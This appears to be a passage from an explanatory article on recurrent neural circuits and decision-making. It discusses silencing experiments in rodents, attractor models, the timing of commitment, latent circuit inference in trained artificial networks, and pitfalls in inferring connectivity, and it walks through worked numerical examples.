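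*Cortical and Subcortical Contributions to Short-Term Memory for Orienting Movements* (Kopec, Erlich and colleagues, 2015) reports this kind of result in rats trained to remember which way to turn. The researchers used light to briefly silence either the frontal orienting fields (FOF), an area of the frontal cortex, or the superior colliculus. As the trial went on, FOF activity represented the coming turn more strongly, but silencing did less damage to performance. Ranking moments by how well FOF activity encoded the turn would therefore give the wrong order for their causal contribution.

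Kopec and colleagues could explain both results with an attractor model in which the memory relies equally on cortical and subcortical regions. In a simple version of this model, each of two areas holds half of the difference, so silencing one removes half. The noise again has a variance of 1 per step.

| | Difference before silencing | Difference after silencing | Trials on which later noise reverses the choice |
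|---|---|---|---|
| Early, nothing silenced | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Early, one area | 1 | 0.5 | 37% |
| Late, nothing silenced | 10 | 10 | practically none |
| Late, one area | 10 | 5 | under 1% |
| Late, both areas | 10 | 0 | 50% |

Late in the trial, silencing either area alone has almost no effect, while silencing both destroys the memory. Kopec and colleagues found a similar pattern in rats. Silencing the FOF and the colliculus together while the rats were holding the memory impaired their performance by more than the sum of the separate impairments. They also confirmed a prediction that the effect of silencing would depend on the difficulty of the trial, and that this dependence would change over time.

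Silencing either area had equivalent effects, which NYU Shanghai calls somewhat surprising because the colliculus is evolutionarily old and researchers had not thought it played a part in short-term memory. The experiment is good evidence that memory for a choice can depend on a loop between areas, but it does not show that the choice always becomes irreversible. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) used a task in which the evidence could change direction, and found that FOF activity reversed when their model of the rat's behaviour predicted a change of mind. The FOF also represented the evidence with a gain that rose until the time when the rat might have to act, so a signal can grow stronger without its area becoming more important to the decision.

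If the undecided state is itself an attractor, the noise that matters most comes at a different time on each trial. Martí and colleagues simulated this case, in which the stimulus makes a choice more likely but does not push the network out of indecision. Small fluctuations die away until one is large enough to carry the network into one of the two decision states. When the noise is weak, decision times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of deciding in the next instant is the same however long the network has been undecided. Early noise therefore has no special influence, and the decision depends mostly on the fluctuation that triggers the escape.

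### Silencing one hemisphere or both

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced the premotor cortex of mice preparing a movement. The activity that distinguished one planned movement from another quickly returned after they silenced a large part of the cortex on one side, but did not recover after they silenced both sides. The intact hemisphere must have supplied the information needed to restore this activity in the other.

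Li and colleagues then cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the hemispheres. Each hemisphere could still maintain preparatory activity on its own. The two sides are therefore redundant, like units P and Q earlier, but they also correct each other while connected. The mouse network recovered while the animal was still planning, whereas the bias in Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys took hundreds of trials to fade.

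Areas in a loop can also differ in how well they recover from being silenced. *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory* reports experiments on mice that had to remember a cue across a delay. At the start of the delay, the researchers silenced either AM, a visual area, or M2, a premotor area. Silencing M2 increased errors when the delay was shorter than 1.6 seconds but had no detectable effect when it was longer. Silencing AM increased errors after both short and long delays. Activity representing the cue recovered after the researchers silenced M2, but not after they silenced AM. Apparently, M2 could regain the memory from elsewhere but AM could not. If the researchers had tested only long delays, they would have found no contribution from M2.

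### The moment of commitment

If the network has settled into an attractor, further evidence should no longer change the outcome. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, looked for this moment in 12 rats that heard clicks on the left and right for 0.2 to 1 second and turned towards the side with more. The team recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it. They then trained an artificial network to find a few numbers, $z$, that summarized the activity, and a function $F$ that described how those numbers changed:

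$$\frac{dz}{dt} = F(z,u) + \eta$$

where $u$ represents the clicks and $\eta$ is noise. $F(z,0)$ is the change that the brain activity would undergo without any clicks, and $F(z,u) - F(z,0)$ is the change due to them.

Early in the trial, the clicks drove most of the change in activity. Later, they had little effect and the activity changed mostly on its own. The direction of change turned sharply between the two phases, so the neurons that best represented the evidence were not always those that best represented the final choice. In 21 of the 27 sessions analysed this way, two numbers described the activity significantly better than one. Roxin and Ledberg's single growing difference is therefore too simple to describe the activity in these rats, and the clicks' strong early influence suggests that the rats' loops did not strongly amplify small differences from the start.

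Luo and colleagues next fitted a simpler model, in which evidence accumulates to a limit and each neuron's relation to the total changes when the total reaches that limit. This let them estimate the moment of commitment on individual trials, and they could identify it on 34.7 percent of them. It came at widely varying times after the clicks started, sometimes more than a second before the rat moved.

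The researchers tested the estimated commitment times on 9,397 trials in which commitment came at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks began and at least 0.2 seconds before they ended. Clicks influenced the choice until the estimated moment of commitment, when their influence fell abruptly to zero. This is strong evidence that the rats had stopped using the clicks. If they had still been listening, later clicks would probably have had some influence, though less than before, because a few more clicks rarely reverse a large lead.

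Averaging over trials hides this change. If commitment times are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 second, half of the trials are already committed at 0.6 seconds, so a click at that time has on average half its initial influence. This average declines smoothly even though the change on each trial is sudden. A neuron recorded at 0.6 seconds may be helping to form the decision on one trial and transmitting it on the next.

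Luo and colleagues generally found the same transition in all the brain areas, though the areas differed in degree. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex were most selective for the choice near the beginning and took part more in accumulation. Those in the FOF were most selective towards the end and took part more evenly in accumulation and commitment. Without the estimated commitment times, these differences could look like a decision passing from one area to the next.

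### A small circuit inside a large network

If credit belongs to patterns, experimenters need a way to find the relevant patterns and test them. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed one using artificial recurrent networks. They trained a network of 50 units to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on an earlier cue. They then described its activity with a circuit of only eight nodes, two each for the cue, the colour, the motion and the choice:

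$$y = Qx, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u)$$

The vector $y$ lists the activities of the 50 units and $x$ those of the eight nodes. Each column of $Q$ gives the pattern of activity across the 50 units that corresponds to one node. The matrix $w_{\text{rec}}$ contains the connections between nodes, and $w_{\text{in}}$ the connections to them from the stimulus and cue $u$. The function $f$ sets negative values to zero. The small circuit also has to produce the right choices.

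It reproduced 96 percent of the variance in the large network's activity. In the small circuit, the cue for motion inhibited the colour nodes, and the cue for colour inhibited the motion nodes. Langdon and Engel checked this against the large network's actual connections $W_{\text{rec}}$, which they had not used in the fit. If the description is right, then

$$Q^{\mathsf T}W_{\text{rec}}\,Q = w_{\text{rec}}$$

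The two sides had a correlation of 0.89.

The same relation translates a change in the small circuit into one in the large network. Changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\delta$ corresponds to adding $\delta\,q_i q_j^{\mathsf T}$ to the large network's connections, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$. If each pattern covers 25 units equally, with an entry of 0.2 for each, a change of 0.5 between the nodes becomes a change of only 0.02 in each of 625 connections. Someone altering these connections one at a time might see no effect.

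When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion cue to colour in this distributed way, colour began to influence the network's judgments of motion, as the small circuit had predicted. Weakening the excitation from red to the choice of right made the network choose right less often on colour trials. Langdon and Engel also trained a linear decoder to read motion from the large network. The decoder found a strong motion signal even when motion was irrelevant. Stimulating the network along the decoder's direction had little effect on its choices, but stimulating it along the motion pattern from the small circuit shifted them.

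Several circuits can perform the same task, so knowing the task is not enough to say exactly how a given network performs it. Across 200 trained networks, Langdon and Engel found three main groups of solutions. All three suppressed the irrelevant feature, but two treated the stimuli asymmetrically.

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys also fitted a circuit that suppresses the irrelevant feature. Earlier analyses of the same recordings had found little suppression. Langdon and Engel also found less when they set the connections between nodes to zero, so assuming that the variables interact affects the result. The suppression was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes on trials where colour and motion favoured opposite answers, which supports the proposed circuit. But the patterns accounted for only 11 and 7 percent of the variance in the two monkeys' recordings, and no one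 has tested them by changing the monkeys' neural activity.

### Why inferred connections can be wrong

Experimenters rarely know the connections in an animal's brain, so they often infer them from activity. Loops make this difficult because a signal can travel between two neurons by many routes. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* explains that as recurrent connections become stronger, longer routes affect how two neurons' activities vary together. Two neurons can then be closely correlated without being directly connected.

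A longer recording does not necessarily reveal which way a loop runs. Suppose that A drives B, B drives C, and C drives A, each with strength $w$ and a delay of one step, but the recording captures only every second step. The best linear prediction of each recorded step from the previous one then uses the square of the connection matrix, which contains connections of strength $w^2$ from A to C, from C to B and from B to A. The inferred loop therefore runs backwards, and a longer recording only makes the experimenter more certain of the wrong direction. These false connections might be ignored if $w$ is 0.1, because their strength is then 0.01, but if $w$ is 0.9 their strength is 0.81.

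Such errors are not confined to slow recordings. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that common methods for separating the influence of recorded neurons from other influences typically have systematic errors. One cause is that different combinations of influences fit the data equally well. Accurately selecting which influences to include before estimating their strength reduces the errors.

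A loop can also be confused with a changing input. Activity of 1, 1.2 and 1.44 at successive steps could come from a loop that multiplies by 1.2, or from a unit without a loop whose input rises in the same way. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* describes this problem in a model of the motor cortex. The model reproduced recorded activity about equally well with strong recurrent connections and with none, provided that the external inputs were adjusted to suit each case.

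*Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* inferred the connections of a simulated network of 1,000 neurons with fewer than 1 percent misclassified under ideal conditions, and the error rate remained low in several less ideal cases. But dividing credit also requires accurate connection strengths, because small errors in strength compound around a loop. If an experimenter estimates the growth factor in the ten-step example as 1.1 instead of 1.2, the first step's share falls from 31 to 20 percent.

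### Single units or the collective pattern

One position is that individual credit is still meaningful in a loop, though harder to measure. In Koulakov and colleagues' linear model, every unit has its own noise, and the variance this noise adds to the output is well defined however the units are wired. The 200 equally noisy neurons in groups A and B would each get half a percent of the credit. Real cells can also differ greatly in influence. Cell 208 could alter the leech's choice when many other candidate cells could not, and silencing RIM made the nematode's response to a smell more reliable.

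On the opposing view, a unit in a loop makes no contribution of its own to the process that turns noise into a choice. Neither A nor B can grow when the other is held still, so removing one at a time cannot divide the factor of 1.2 between them. Langdon and Engel's large network is a more realistic case, because the connections that suppress the irrelevant feature form a pattern across many units. In Li and colleagues' mice, even a large part of one hemisphere was replaceable while the other hemisphere was working.

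Stimulation can distinguish a unit's effect from the effect of the pattern. Suppose the difference in the ten-step example is the summed activity of the 100 neurons in group A minus the summed activity of the 100 in group B, and each neuron's own noise has a variance of 1.

| Stimulation at the first step | Choice of A |
|---|---|
| One A neuron raised by 2 | 53% |
| All 200 neurons raised by 0.1 | 50% |
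| A neurons raised by 0.1, B neurons lowered by 0.1 | 79% |

Detecting the single neuron's effect would take about 2,000 trials with stimulation and as many without. A much weaker push to each neuron has a large effect if it follows the pattern and no effect if it raises both groups equally.

A single neuron affects the decision, so it can receive some of the credit along with the pattern. But the size of its effect depends on how the rest of the network amplifies it, and near an attractor the same perturbation may have no effect. Individual shares are therefore a reasonable way to divide up the noise that tips a balanced decision, if one specifies the moment and the state of the network. They describe the competition itself poorly, because it depends on connections among all the units and, in the two-unit example, on an inhibitory unit whose variability share is zero.
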